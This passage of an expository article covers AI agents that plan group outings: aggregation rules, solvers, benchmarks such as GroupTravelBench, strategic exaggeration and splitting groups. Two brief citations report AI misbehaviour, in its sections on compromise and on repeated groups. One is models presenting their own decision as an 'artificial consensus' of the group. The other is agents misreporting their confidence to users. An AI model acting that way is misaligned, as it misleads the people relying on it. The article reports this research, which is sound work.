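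The formula also counts decisions without measuring how much they mattered to anyone. A more direct method is to keep a running total for each person and apply the rule to those totals. After a Saturday at the museum, the totals are 9, 9, 9 and 1. The product rule then picks the boat, and least misery picks climbing, which brings everyone to between 10 and 12.

An agent that remembers past outings can still be short-sighted. If the friends start from zero and the agent applies least misery to the running totals, it picks the garden on the first Saturday, which gives everyone 5. The garden is then again the best next step for whoever is worst off, so the agent picks it every week. If the friends know they will meet three times, the agent should plan all three outings together.

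Felfernig and colleagues report that groups tend to favour least misery for important decisions, such as choosing an apartment, and averaging for restaurants and films. This makes sense if a group can make up for a dull dinner the next month but can't do the same for a bad apartment.

### Too many plans to check one by one

The friends' three afternoons allow $4^3 = 64$ sequences, which a computer can check instantly. But for a city trip, there are about 37 million billion ways to choose 10 sights out of 50 and put them in order, and a computer checking a million per second would need almost 1,200 years to check them all. Adding people doesn't increase the number of plans as long as everyone stays together, because each person only adds another row of scores. If each of the four friends could do something different each afternoon, however, there would be almost 17 million plans instead of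 64.

Finding the best plan can be NP-hard even for one person. *Optimizing Tourist Trip Design for Urban Sustainability*, a study of sightseeing in Perugia, proves this for its version of the single-tourist problem. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem without the running time growing extremely fast as the problem gets larger.

This concerns the worst cases, and solvers, the programs that solve integer programs, often do much better in practice. A solver can discard large numbers of plans by working out the best that any of them could achieve. Suppose it has already found a plan that gives the worst-off friend 15. Dev's highest score for anything other than climbing is 5, so no plan without climbing can give Dev more than 15 over three afternoons. The solver can therefore drop all 27 such plans without checking each one. Once it has dealt with every possibility this way,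 it has proved that no better plan exists.

When a problem is too large for this, or the users won't wait, planners use heuristics, which look for a good plan but don't guarantee the best one. Sylejmani and colleagues use tabu search. Their program starts with a random itinerary and improves it through small changes, such as inserting a sight, replacing one or swapping two. A search like this easily gets stuck at an itinerary that no small change can improve, even though a much better one exists. To avoid this, the program keeps a list of recent moves that it may not use again for a while, unless one of them leads to the best itinerary found so far. From time to time it also deletes visits or starts again from a new random itinerary.

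In tests with one tourist, the program took about six seconds on average and came within 9.2% of the best scores in the literature. Some of that gap was unavoidable, because the best scores came from versions of the problem with fewer constraints. For groups of two to ten, a version of the program that allows sub-groups took about 21 seconds. A slower setting took 154 seconds and found plans only 1.5% better. People planning at home might accept the longer wait, but people already out on the street probably wouldn't.

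For a group that stays together, Sylejmani and colleagues merge everyone into one virtual tourist, who has the group's average score for each sight, the smallest budget of any member and the strictest limit on each kind of sight. Such a limit can force the program to replace a sight with one that every member scores lower. In one example, two women travel with a man who will see at most one piece of architecture. Because of his limit, the program leaves out a building that the women score 45 and the man scores 50, and sends all three to a sight that the women score 0 and the man scores 45. The program is right to respect the limit, but before settling on this plan, an agent should ask the man whether he really meant it.

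A program can also shrink the search by keeping track of less information. Liu, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Group Utility in Itinerary Planning*, plan routes for all the visitors to a theme park. If everybody gets the same supposedly ideal route, they all queue at the same rides, so the program gives each new arrival a route that takes the others into account. In their earlier version, the computing time grew factorially with the size of the park, as $1 \times 2 \times 3 \times \dots \times n$. They now summarise the crowd in a table and let each route depend only on the one before it, so the program can handle parks with 25 and 27 attractions. The published version, by Liu, Gunawan and colleagues (2025), reports higher group utility than the competing methods in four parks.

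Their group is a crowd of strangers, and the program rates each ride by its popularity instead of by each visitor's taste. But summarising also works for the four friends. Only the number of times they do each activity matters, not the order, so their 64 sequences reduce to 20 sets of totals.

Ant colony methods are another option. Many simulated ants build routes, and later ants are more likely to follow stretches that appeared in good earlier routes. *A novel group tour trip recommender model for personalized travel* (2025) applies this method to groups that may split up along the way.

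### A language model that hands the search to a solver

A language model can also write an itinerary without a solver. It can handle requests such as "somewhere not too touristy", which are hard to turn into constraints. But its plan may violate a hard preference, and it can't show that no better plan exists. A solver can guarantee that its plan meets every hard preference and that no other plan scores higher, but only for the constraints and scores that someone has written down.

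*To the Globe (TTG)* (Ju, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), an early system from Meta, combines a language model with an exact solver. The language model, trained for the task, turns a traveller's request into a structured form with fields for budget, flights and hotels. The solver then finds the cheapest trip that satisfies the form. Its variables record where the traveller is in each time slot, and its constraints require that the traveller is in one place at a time and changes place only by taking a flight. The translation took about 2.5 seconds and the solver 0.6 seconds.

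The guarantee holds only if the translation is right. The model got every field right in 92% of 21,800 test requests. Accuracy fell from 96% for requests with four wishes about flights to below 80% for those with seven or eight. Ju and colleagues also scored each trip the system found by comparing its cost with that of the best possible trip, and gave it 0 if it violated the traveller's real wishes. The average score was 0.979 out of 1 overall, but only 0.726 when the translation contained an error. Some of these errors arose because another language model, which had written the test requests from completed forms, sometimes left out a wish, such as avoiding overnight flights.

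Ju and colleagues also showed 50 requests and the resulting trips to 1,385 frequent travellers. On a five-point scale for whether the trip satisfied the request, 53% of the ratings were the top mark and 13% were 3 or below. But the requests came from the computer-generated test set, so the participants were judging trips they hadn't asked for. They also couldn't check whether a better trip existed.

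TTG plans for a single traveller. A group version would need one form per person and one of the group objectives described above, but the solver would work in the same way. Translation errors would be a bigger problem. If the agent translates each person's wishes correctly 92% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all four friends right only 72% of the time. The rest of the time, the solver would optimize for a wrong version of at least one friend's wishes. This is another reason to read the constraints back to each person before the search starts.

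Language models have become much better at writing code in the two years since TTG, so an agent no longer needs a fixed form. It can write the integer program itself and run a solver on it. This also makes it easier to include unusual wishes, such as Ana's condition about the boat. The agent still has to check that the program expresses what people said. If it reversed the inequality in Ben's budget constraint, for example, the solver would find an optimal solution to the program, but the plan could exceed his budget.

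### How accurately models apply a stated rule

An agent might have the language model apply the rule directly, without code. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, tested how well this works with four small models that can run on an ordinary computer. The test used 1,000 simulated groups of two, four or eight people, with random ratings for 5 to 50 items. Each model was given the ratings and a description of one rule, and had to name the winning item.

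Phi4, the largest of the four models, was right 83% of the time, and nearly always with up to 80 ratings. Mistral reached 73%, helped by its tendency to list more items than necessary, since naming any one of several tied winners was enough. Llama and Gemma reached 56%. All four got worse from 100 ratings on. Across the models, most pleasure was the easiest rule, with 82% accuracy, probably because it only requires finding the highest number in the table. Accuracy was 69% for approval voting, 62% for the sum and 58% for least misery, which requires finding the lowest rating for every item and then the highest of those.

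The layout of the ratings made a large difference. These are Phi4's results with 50 items:

| Number of ratings | Listed by item | Listed by person | Listed by item, with three solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 59% | 93% |
| 200 | 53% | 24% | 92% |
| 400 | 40% | 16% | 71% |

When the ratings are listed by person, the model has to find each activity's score in every person's list before it can compare activities. An agent that talks to people one at a time collects scores in this form, so it should regroup them by activity before applying a rule. Giving the model solved examples helped even more. Asking it to explain its answer, or using film titles instead of item numbers, made no significant difference.

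The newer models that Du tested made no mistakes with the sum and least-misery rules, but each problem had only ten ratings, and Phi4 was also nearly perfect on problems of that size. Du's result therefore doesn't show how the newer models would do with eight people and 50 activities. They would very likely beat the small models of 2025, but nobody needs to rely on that, because a few lines of code can apply any of these rules correctly to a table of any size.

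Code matters even more when the agent plans several outings at once. With 50 activities and three afternoons, there are 19,600 ways to choose three different activities, and each has a separate total score for every member of the group. An ordinary computer can compare all of these in less than a second, but a language model can't do so reliably without running code. The model is more useful for finding out what people want, writing it down as scores and constraints, and checking with them that these are right.

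## Asking people to give way, and the incentive to exaggerate

A search finds the best plan for the wishes the agent has recorded, but even that plan may leave someone with a miserable afternoon. The agent can then ask for a compromise, in which someone agrees to drop or weaken a stated preference. Dev might put up with the museum, or the other three might settle for the boat. If nobody gives way, the group can split up for a while.

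### One request at a time

In GroupTravelBench, an agent that notices a conflict describes it to one traveller and proposes a specific change, such as taking the high-speed train instead of flying. If the traveller agrees, the software checks that the agent had just asked them, then changes their form. If the traveller refuses, their wish stays as it was. The agent may then ask somebody else or adjust the plan, but Cheng and colleagues tell it not to raise the same conflict with the same person more than twice.

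Travellers give way only when asked. Each task fixes in advance which of them are willing, depending on the kind of group, and even a willing traveller can agree only twice. Without this cap, the agent could settle every conflict by asking the most obliging person.

Under the cap, giving up a mild liking for Cantonese food counts as much as visiting a temple after refusing to enter it. With real people, the agent should also track how much each concession matters to the person making it. Dev gives up more by accepting the museum than any of the other three does by accepting the boat. But the museum needs only Dev's agreement, while the boat needs three people's, so an agent that looks for the quickest agreement will tend to ask whoever is in the minority to give way.

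The benchmark's scoring also stops counting a traveller's dislike of an activity once they agree to it. A traveller who drops a refusal and then visits the temple gets 0 points for the visit instead of −2, as if they had never minded. A real agent should record the agreement and keep the original score. If Dev agrees to the museum, the agent may choose it, but Dev's score for it is still 1.

### Agents rarely asked

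Across four of the models, 67% of the tasks had no successful compromise and only 2% had two or more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most active model, obtained an average of 0.65 successful compromises per task. GPT-5.1 obtained 0.26, although it had the longest conversations. An average task contains about 7.5 conflicts, so even DeepSeek-V4-Pro obtained only about one compromise for every twelve conflicts.

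Cheng and colleagues suggest two causes. The models handle conflicts poorly and often plan around obvious ones. They also find out too little about what people want, so they miss many conflicts.

The agents are not to blame for all of the 67%. Nearly a quarter of the tasks contain no conflict, and the count leaves out requests that travellers refused. The agents' instructions also suggest asking only when the points don't make the trade-off clear. The agents have little reason to ask someone to drop a "must", because a plan loses no points by leaving one out. Asking gains points only if the traveller names a substitute that the plan can include, lifts a refusal or raises a cap.

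But models seem to have a more general weakness in interpreting preferences. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models systematically fail to tell whether people's stated preferences settle a choice or leave it open. An agent built on such a model may present its own decision as the group's, which the paper calls an "artificial consensus".

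In MAP, Lee and colleagues ask people to give way later, after a draft plan that lists the conflicts and proposed solutions. They took this order from a method for resolving conflicts between people, and after their user study they stressed that users should verify the solutions. This order requires fewer questions, but anyone who does badly under the draft has to object to a plan that already looks finished.

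### Agreement without satisfaction

Even when everyone agrees to a plan, someone may still be unhappy with it. *AI Tour Meeting* (Kikuta, 2026) simulates groups of three travellers, each with their own personality and goals, all played by the small language model Qwen3.5-9B. The travellers take turns to search for information, ask each other questions and propose a one-day itinerary. The other two vote on each proposal. The meeting ends when all three in a row say they are satisfied with the current itinerary, or after 100 turns. A language model then plays each traveller once more and scores the result from 1 to 10 against that traveller's goals.

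Kikuta ran 50 meetings at each of three levels of conflict:

| | Aligned | Mixed | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average turns | 10.3 | 12.1 | 25.9 |
| Average proposals | 2.3 | 2.7 | 6.5 |
| Meetings ending in consensus | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Average satisfaction | 8.93 | 8.39 | 7.13 |
| Travellers scoring 4 or below | 0.7% | 1.3% | 11.3% |

When preferences conflicted, 17 of the 150 travellers (11.3%) were unhappy. Only three of those meetings, with nine participants in total, ended without consensus, so at least eight of the 17 had declared themselves satisfied, even though their instructions told them not to choose "satisfied" just because the others had or because the discussion was going in circles.

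Elena was one of the unhappy travellers. The other two people in her meeting kept rejecting her proposals, until one of them, Jisoo, urged her to bring the meeting to a close. Elena gave in and later scored the itinerary 3. In another meeting, after the group had rejected Noah's proposal twice, Leila proposed an itinerary on his behalf that included what he wanted. A planning agent is well placed to do the same. When someone agrees to a plan, the agent should also ask them to score it, because "fine, let's do that" could mean a 3 or an 8.

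In a separate test, the travellers spoke in a fixed order, and Kikuta ran every meeting three times so that each of them spoke first, second and third. The order made no significant difference when preferences were aligned. When they weren't, the groups accepted proposals from the second and third speakers significantly more often than proposals from the first. Later speakers had already heard the others' objections. Most of the first speakers' successful proposals came after they had asked the others for input, so an agent that drafts a plan before asking anyone probably has the same disadvantage as a first speaker.

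These travellers and their satisfaction are simulated, so the percentages may not carry over to real groups. Real people also give way before anyone asks them to. In *More Than the Sum of Its Members*, Jameson asked 22 students to state their hotel preferences, once on their own and once while seeing an imaginary travel companion's preferences. They tended to move towards the companion's preferences and said they wanted to make agreement easier. An agent that shows everyone's wishes too early may therefore fail to detect a conflict.

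### How exaggeration pays

People can also misreport in the other direction. Suppose Dev knows the other friends' scores and that the agent uses the sum rule. If he is honest, the group goes to the museum, which he scores 1. If he reports 0 for the museum and 10 for the boat, which he really scores 4, the boat wins by 31 to 27. A smaller lie, raising only the boat's score from 4 to 8, would also be enough.

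Other rules are just as open to this, and some are worse:

| Rule | Honest choice | Misreport | New choice | True score of the person lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Museum | Dev: museum 0, boat 10 | Boat | 1 → 4 |
| Least misery | Garden | Ana: garden 0 | Boat | 5 → 7 |
| Least misery | Garden | Ana: 0 for all but the museum | Museum | 5 → 9 |
| Product | Boat | Dev: 0 for all but climbing | Climbing | 4 → 10 |
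| Highest total with a minimum of 4 | Boat | Dev: boat 3 | Garden | 4 → 5 |

Under least misery and the product rule, anyone can veto an activity by scoring it 0, so one dishonest person among honest ones can get their favourite activity. Under the sum rule, the best Dev can get by lying is the boat. Adding a minimum score to the sum rule brings back a weak veto, but in this example Dev gains only one point by using it.

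If the others realize that Dev is exaggerating, they can exaggerate too. If Ana reports 10 for the museum and 0 for the boat, the museum wins again, by 28 to 24. Once everyone reports only 0s and 10s, the sum rule just counts how many people approve of each activity, and the reports no longer show how strongly anyone feels.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Choosing a different rule doesn't completely remove the incentive to exaggerate. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers any rule that picks a winner from people's rankings without using chance, and under which at least three options can win. Under such a rule, either one person always gets their way, or somebody can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their ranking. Asking for scores instead of rankings doesn't help. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) applies the result to a robot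 that learns what several people want by watching them act and then acts for all of them. When the watching phase matters little to people compared with what the robot does later, the only deterministic methods that never reward misleading the robot are those that obey one person and those that allow only two outcomes.

The theorem doesn't imply that lying always helps, or that people will find a lie that does. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) built 300 small elections in which one voter could gain by misreporting. A randomly filled-in ballot helped that voter only 22% of the time. But a person with their own AI agent doesn't have to guess. If a program knows the other friends' scores, it can instantly try all 14,641 ways to score four activities with whole numbers from 0 to 10.

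The theorem also assumes that people may rank the options in any order. If instead everyone has an ideal point on a scale and likes options less the further they are from it, the group can choose the median of the ideal points and nobody will gain by exaggerating. Suppose three friends want to meet at 10:00, 11:00 and 14:00. The median is 11:00, and it stays there if the third friend asks for 20:00 instead. The average would move from 11:40 to 13:40. Jameson used the median in a program that helped groups agree on what they wanted from a holiday, partly because almost anyone can see why exaggerating doesn't work.

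The median suits choices along a scale, such as start times or the length of a walk, but it ignores how much people mind the result. The four activities happen to form a scale too, from the museum through the boat and the garden to climbing. Three of the four friends like the museum best, so the median is the museum whatever Dev reports.

Removing the incentive to lie can reduce a group's total welfare. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study language models trained on feedback from several people. They prove that people can manipulate both a method that maximises average welfare and one that protects the worst-off person, and that under the first, a single dishonest person can do almost unlimited damage. But any method that makes lying pointless achieves, in the worst case, at most $1/k$ of the best possible total welfare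 for $k$ people, or a quarter for four people.

The friends' case is much milder than this worst case. The agent could pick one friend at random and let them choose, which gives nobody a reason to lie. The group would go to the museum three times out of four and climbing otherwise, with an average total of 25, the same as on the boat. But somebody is sure to lose badly, as with tossing a coin between the museum and climbing.

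### Evidence of misreporting

An early version of MusicFX, the gym's music system, dropped any genre that someone in the gym said they hated. Jameson reports that some people manipulated it by marking whatever was playing as hated, to force an immediate change. But in the survey of 22 students, very few were inclined to manipulate a plan for a holiday with friends, or suspected their friends of doing so. Most said they would worry about manipulation in a group with less trust.

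It is much less clear what people do with a shared language-model agent. GroupTravelBench can't show this, because its simulated travellers are instructed to state their preferences accurately. The closest recent evidence concerns AI agents that report preferences on someone's behalf. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had language models take part in procedures that assign people to jobs or school places. The models reported truthfully at substantially higher rates than human subjects had in comparable experiments. But they were not always more truthful under one procedure where lying can't improve the outcome than under another where it can.

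### Budgets, payments and vetoes

An agent could give everyone the same number of points to distribute, so that nobody can give high scores to everything. Suppose each friend's scores have to add up to 20. Dev's already do, and the agent scales the others' down a little. With honest scores, the museum beats the boat 24.5 to 22.3. If Dev puts 10 points each on the boat and climbing, the boat wins 28.3 to 23.5. The fixed total doesn't prevent this exaggeration because Dev can take points from the garden, which wasn't going to win anyway.

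Payments work better in theory. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each person pays for the loss their report causes the others. If Dev's exaggeration moves the group to the boat, the other three's total falls from 27 to 21, so Dev would owe the equivalent of 6 points for a gain of 3 and would do better to be honest. If all four are honest, nobody pays anything. But the agent would need to know what a point is worth in money. In a second paper also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) object that willingness to pay is hard to link to how much people care, especially when some are richer than others. Most friends would also find it odd to be charged for their preferences.

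The same paper proposes that lying should have a natural drawback. People first choose something for themselves, and the robot learns from that choice. Someone who pretends to like boats then has to spend time on a boat. Let $\beta$ be how much a person cares about the results of their own choice compared with the results of the robot's. If all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to $M$, lying never benefits the liar once $\beta > M$. For a single choice, this is because choosing anything but your favourite loses you at least $\beta$ and gains you at most $M$.

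A smaller personal consequence also discourages exaggeration. Fickinger and colleagues consider three voters with three options, where each voter's scores add up to 1 and the option with the most votes wins. A third of the possible sets of scores allow manipulation. If voters care as much about the results of their own choice as about the group's, the share falls to a ninth. Similarly, a planning agent could give more weight to what Dev does on free Saturdays than to what he says about boats. It would need his permission to look, though, and people may enjoy different things alone than with friends.

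A limited veto is easier to arrange. Each friend could rule out one activity a month without giving a reason. Dev could use his veto on the museum, and the sum rule would then pick the boat. Unlike the gym's users, he would have a reason not to use his veto on a mild dislike. The limit shouldn't apply to allergies or real spending caps, but Dev could exploit that exception by presenting his dislike as a refusal that the agent has to respect. The agent can ask what would happen if the group went anyway, but it can't check the answer. Even so, accepting an occasional false refusal is better than ignoring a real one.

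The easiest precaution is to collect everyone's scores before showing them to anybody. Dev then has to guess how far to exaggerate. Under the sum rule, if he overrates the boat and the others don't much like the museum, his score may stop the group from choosing the garden, which he prefers. But 14 of Jameson's 22 students said they would rather see other people's preferences while entering their own. The agent can show the scores once everyone has answered and let people revise them if they give a reason, for example that they hadn't realised the climbing wall had an easy route.

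### Groups that meet again

Friends who meet every week have reputations to protect, which probably discourages blatant lies but doesn't guarantee honesty. *The Confidence Game* (2026) describes experiments in which language-model agents reported to a user how confident they were about a task the user could delegate to them. The agents misreported their confidence in every situation tested, even though they weighed the immediate fee against their reputation.

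Meeting repeatedly also gives people new reasons to misreport. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) points out that most payment schemes for honest feedback cover a single round, and that people who report repeatedly have more room to misreport for long-term influence. An agent that gives extra weight to whoever lost out in the past rewards people for seeming disappointed. If Dev rates the boat trip a 2 every Sunday, whether or not he enjoyed it, the agent will soon choose climbing instead.

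A point budget makes more sense for such a group if it covers a whole season instead of one Saturday. A friend who spends 10 points on the boat this week then has 10 fewer for climbing next month, which gives them a reason not to exaggerate. This works only while people have future outings they care about, so on the last Saturday everyone might as well spend all the points they have left.

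## Deciding when to split the group

If nobody is willing to compromise, the friends can spend part of the day apart. Ana, Ben and Chloe go to the museum, Dev goes climbing, and all four meet for dinner. Everyone does their favourite activity, so the scores are 9, 9, 9 and 10, and the total of 37 is the highest any plan could give this group.

But the friends gave those scores for going together, and if they split up, they lose some of each other's company. The price per person can also rise, since a boat that rents for 120 euros costs 30 each for four people and 40 each for three. The sub-groups also have to travel to different places and meet up again. Suppose the museum visit ends at 16:00, fifteen minutes from the restaurant, and Dev finishes climbing at 16:30, forty minutes away. Dinner can't start before 17:10, so the other three wait for almost an hour.

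An agent can use price lists and timetables to work out how splitting the group would affect money and time, then add these effects to its existing constraints. For example, it can calculate Ben's cost using the price per head for his sub-group instead of the whole group, and require dinner to start after the last person arrives. But it can't look up how much the friends would miss each other, so it has to ask them.

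### How much the friends would miss each other

Suppose each person loses $t$ points for every friend in the other group. The split separates Ana, Ben and Chloe from one friend each, so each gets $9-t$. It separates Dev from three, so he gets $10-3t$. Whether the split beats the best joint plan depends on $t$ and on the aggregation rule.

Under the sum rule, the split scores

$$3(9-t) + (10-3t) = 37 - 6t,$$

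which is more than the museum's 28 if $t$ is below 1.5. Under least misery, Dev's score decides once $t$ is above 0.5, and $10-3t$ is higher than the garden's 5 if $t$ is below 1.67. Under the product rule, the split has to beat the boat. At $t=2$ it gives the friends 7, 7, 7 and 4, which are exactly their scores for the boat, so the split wins if $t$ is below 2.

| Points lost per absent friend | Sum | Least misery | Product |
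|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | Split | Split | Split |
| 1.5 to 1.67 | Museum together | Split | Split |
| 1.67 to 2 | Museum together | Garden together | Split |
| Above 2 | Museum together | Garden together | Boat together |

The choice of rule therefore also determines when the friends split up. If $t$ is 1.8, Dev goes to the museum under the sum rule and scores 1, although he would score 4.6 alone at the climbing wall. The default suggested earlier for groups that can't agree on a rule is to pick the highest total among plans that give everyone at least 4. With that default, the agent chooses the split when $t$ is below 2 and the boat when $t$ is above 2.

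Below 2, the split is also better than the boat for all four friends. An agent that compares only joint plans could miss this and recommend the boat as a compromise.

Few people could say how many points an absent friend is worth, but they can say which of two concrete plans they prefer. If Dev would rather climb alone than go on the boat with everyone, his $t$ is below 2. If he would also rather climb alone than go to the garden with everyone, his $t$ is below 1.67. The agent should ask the others the same kind of question, because $t$ can differ from person to person. It can even be negative, for example for a parent who wants time alone during a long family holiday.

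### The person who goes alone

Dev loses three times as much company as any of the others. In general, if a group splits into groups of $a$ and $b$ people, everyone in the first misses $b$ friends and everyone in the second misses $a$, so the total loss is $2abt$. For four friends, the total loss is $6t$ if one goes off alone and $8t$ if they split into pairs. For six, the gap is wider: $10t$ if one goes alone and $18t$ if they split into threes. An agent that minimizes only the total loss therefore tends to separate one person from the rest, even though this puts the largest loss on that person.

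Counting absent friends may also be the wrong way to measure the loss. Ana still has Ben and Chloe at the museum and may hardly notice that Dev is missing, while Dev has nobody to talk to. The table shows how large Dev's loss can be before each rule keeps the group together, if the other three lose nothing.

| Rule | Everyone misses each absent friend equally | Only Dev minds |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 points | 9 points |
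| Least misery | 5 points | 5 points |
| Product | 6 points | 8.1 points |

The sum rule is the most likely to keep the friends together if they all miss each other, and the least likely if only Dev misses the others. Least misery has the same threshold for splitting the group in both cases because it ignores what the other three lose. When only Dev minds, the sum rule would send him climbing alone for an afternoon worth barely more than 1 point to him, so an agent that uses it should be especially careful to find out how the person who would be alone feels. It should ask in private, since Dev may well say "go without me" to be polite.

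### One point for each extra sub-group

GroupTravelBench uses a much simpler penalty. Cheng and colleagues subtract $K-1$ points from the group's total each time the travellers divide into $K$ sub-groups. If six travellers form two teams in the morning and three in the afternoon, the plan loses $1+2=3$ points. The penalty doesn't depend on who is separated from whom or for how long, so a plan loses one point whether it leaves one traveller alone or divides the six into two groups of three.

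A two-way split loses the plan 1 point, but granting one "must" gains 2. Granting a single mild wish gains 1, so the plan breaks even. Splitting also settles the common clash in which one traveller insists on a sight that another refuses. Their points would cancel out if both went, but if only the traveller who wants to see it goes, the plan gains 2 points and loses 1 for the split.

Cheng and colleagues introduced the penalty to stop agents from splitting the group just to make planning easier, not to measure the value of company. They tell the agent to keep everyone together by default, and to consider a split only when strong wishes still conflict after it has asked for a compromise. The scoring supports this order, because the plan gains 2 points if the traveller who refused the sight gives way and the whole group goes, but only 1 if the group splits.

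For real groups, though, the penalty has a serious gap, because it lowers the group's total but no one's individual score. The benchmark's fairness ratio divides the lowest individual score by the highest, so it ignores the penalty. By this measure, the friends' split is 90% fair however lonely Dev is, compared with 57% for the boat and 11% for the museum. If the individual scores included the loss of company, the split's ratio would fall to 73% at $t=1.5$ and to 57% at $t=2$.

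Travellers may separate for sights, meals, rest and local transport, but everyone has to stay in the same hotel and take the same train or flight between cities. Splitting can help with clashes over food, which occur in 56% of the tasks, and over what kinds of sights to see, which occur in 43%. It can't help with clashes over transport between cities or the class of hotel, each of which occurs in about a quarter. If one traveller wants to fly and another would rather not, the agent has to ask somebody to give way or choose for them.

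A split also makes the plan harder to write. The agent has to list who takes part in each activity, make sure nobody is in two places at once, and schedule each sub-group's journey to wherever the group meets again. Agents often leave out local journeys. The 1,950 plans by DeepSeek-V4-Pro left out about 42,000 of them, or about 22 per plan.

Cheng and colleagues report how many compromises each model obtained, but not how often it split the group. Agents may have split the group less often than they should have to score well on fairness, since even the best model averaged only 54%. But that model had found out less than two thirds of the travellers' wishes, so it may often have been unaware of a reason to split.

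### Fifteen ways to divide four people

To find the best split, an agent would ideally compare every way of dividing the group. Three people can divide in five ways: all together, all apart, or one of the three alone and the other two as a pair. A fourth person can then join any of the existing sub-groups or go alone. This gives two choices if the three are together, three choices for each of the three divisions with a pair, and four choices if they are all apart, so four people can divide in

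$$2 + 3 \times 3 + 4 = 15$$

ways. Each newcomer has more sub-groups to choose from than the last, so the number grows faster and faster. It is 52 for five people, 203 for six and 115,975 for ten. If six people can regroup for each of four half-days, there are about 1.7 billion ways to do so, before anybody has chosen an activity.

A computer can try all the possibilities for four friends and one afternoon. For larger problems, researchers have developed faster methods. In *From Group Recommendations to Group Formation*, Basu Roy, Lakshmanan and Liu (2015) consider a travel agency with several hundred customers and 25 group tours. The customers have rated the sights, and each tour is scored with the sum rule or the least-misery rule. The agency wants to assign each customer to a tour so that the total score over all tours is as high as possible. This problem is NP-hard under both rules.

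Their fast method for least misery works like this when each sub-group gets one activity:

1. Put people together if they have the same favourite and give it the same rating.
2. Keep the sub-groups with the highest scores, until only one more sub-group is allowed.
3. Put everyone else into that last sub-group.

The total is never more than one maximum rating (5 points on a five-point scale) below the best possible. The sub-groups from the second step score at least as well as those in any other arrangement, so only the last sub-group can fall short.

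People who don't fit elsewhere end up in that last sub-group. In one of the paper's examples, six people may form up to three sub-groups. Two people give one item a 5, and two others give another item a 5. The remaining two are grouped only because they are left over, and their sub-group scores 1, for a total of 11. In the best arrangement, which scores 12, one of the leftover people joins a pair whose favourite they rate 4, and the other goes alone and gets a 3. The guarantee holds for the total in both cases, but it doesn't cover how well the people in the last sub-group do.

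Basu Roy and colleagues have no such guarantee for the sum rule, where separating people with the same tastes can raise the total. In their tests, an exact solver couldn't finish in reasonable time with more than 200 people, 100 items and 10 sub-groups. The fast method for least misery took under two minutes with around 100,000 people.

They also asked 60 people to look at sightseeing groups in New York and imagine being one of the ten tourists. About 80% preferred these sub-groups to those from a standard clustering method, which groups people with similar rankings without considering the rule. The advantage was largest when the tourists' tastes differed most. However, the participants didn't go on the tours, and the tourists weren't their friends.

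This method gives no value to company, so the score is highest when everybody is alone. For the four friends under least misery, it would give 9 points to Ana, Ben and Chloe's museum visit and 10 to Dev's climbing, a total of 19. If Ana, Ben and Chloe visited the same museum separately, the total would rise to 37, because each would count as a sub-group scoring 9. Only the limit on the number of sub-groups prevents the method from separating everyone. Ignoring the value of company is acceptable for strangers choosing a guided tour, but it makes no sense for friends.

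### Choosing activities and company together

Ko, Lai and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Item and Subgroup Configurations for Social-Aware VR Shopping*, add a value for company. They plan what a virtual-reality shop displays to a group of friends. The shop has several display slots, and each shopper may see a different product in each slot. Friends who see the same product in the same slot can talk about it. If shopper $u$ sees product $c$, the plan earns

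$$(1-\lambda)\,p(u,c) + \lambda \sum_{v} \tau(u,v,c),$$

where $p(u,c)$ is how much the shopper likes the product, and $\tau(u,v,c)$ is how much they would enjoy looking at it with friend $v$. The sum covers the friends who see it in the same slot, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much company counts compared with the products. The value of company depends on the people as well as the product, and it needn't be mutual. An agent could use the same formula for Dev, who might miss Chloe more than Ana, and might miss her more on a boat than on a climbing wall.

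In the paper's example, four friends look at camera equipment in three slots. If products and company have equal weight, the arrangements score as follows:

| Arrangement | Points from products | Points from company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees their own favourites | 8.25 | 0 | 8.25 |
| All four see the same products | 5.75 | 2.6 | 8.35 |
| Fixed pairs of close friends | 6.7 | 1.7 | 8.4 |
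| Fixed pairs with similar tastes | 8.1 | 0.6 | 8.7 |
| Sub-groups that change with each slot | 8 | 2.35 | 10.35 |

Staying together and splitting up score almost the same here, and fixed pairs score only slightly higher. Changing the sub-groups from slot to slot keeps nearly all the points from both products and company. Three of the friends look at one camera while Bob looks at another. Then Charlie looks at a storage device alone, and finally Alice spends a slot alone, so nobody is alone more than once. On a weekend trip, the group could change sub-groups each half-day instead of staying together the whole time or splitting into the same pairs every day.

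To find such arrangements quickly, Ko and colleagues first solve an easier version of the problem in which a slot can show a shopper fractions of several products, such as a third of a tripod. The program then picks a product, a slot and a threshold at random. It shows the product in that slot to everyone whose fraction is at least the threshold, unless they already have something in that slot or have seen the product elsewhere. It repeats this until every slot is full. Because the threshold is the same for everyone, friends with similar fractions tend to see the same product, which would happen only by coincidence if the program chose for each shopper separately.

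On average, this method achieves at least a quarter of the best possible score, and a version without randomness always does. Both did much better in practice, scoring 9.75 and 9.85 in the camera example and reaching at least 93.7% and 96.4% of the exact solver's result in larger tests. They also beat earlier methods by at least 30%. No fast method can guarantee more than about 97% of the best score unless every NP-hard problem of this kind also has a fast method.

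These percentages only measure how well the methods maximise the formula. In the larger tests, a model estimated how much shoppers valued products and each other's company from data on social networks and reviews. Ko and colleagues' user study with headsets is better evidence for the formula itself, because their score correlated highly with the shoppers' satisfaction.

Shoppers in virtual reality can also rejoin each other instantly, but on a trip through a real city, constant regrouping would be exhausting. One of the paper's extensions would help by counting every pair of friends who are together in one slot and apart in the next, and limiting the total.

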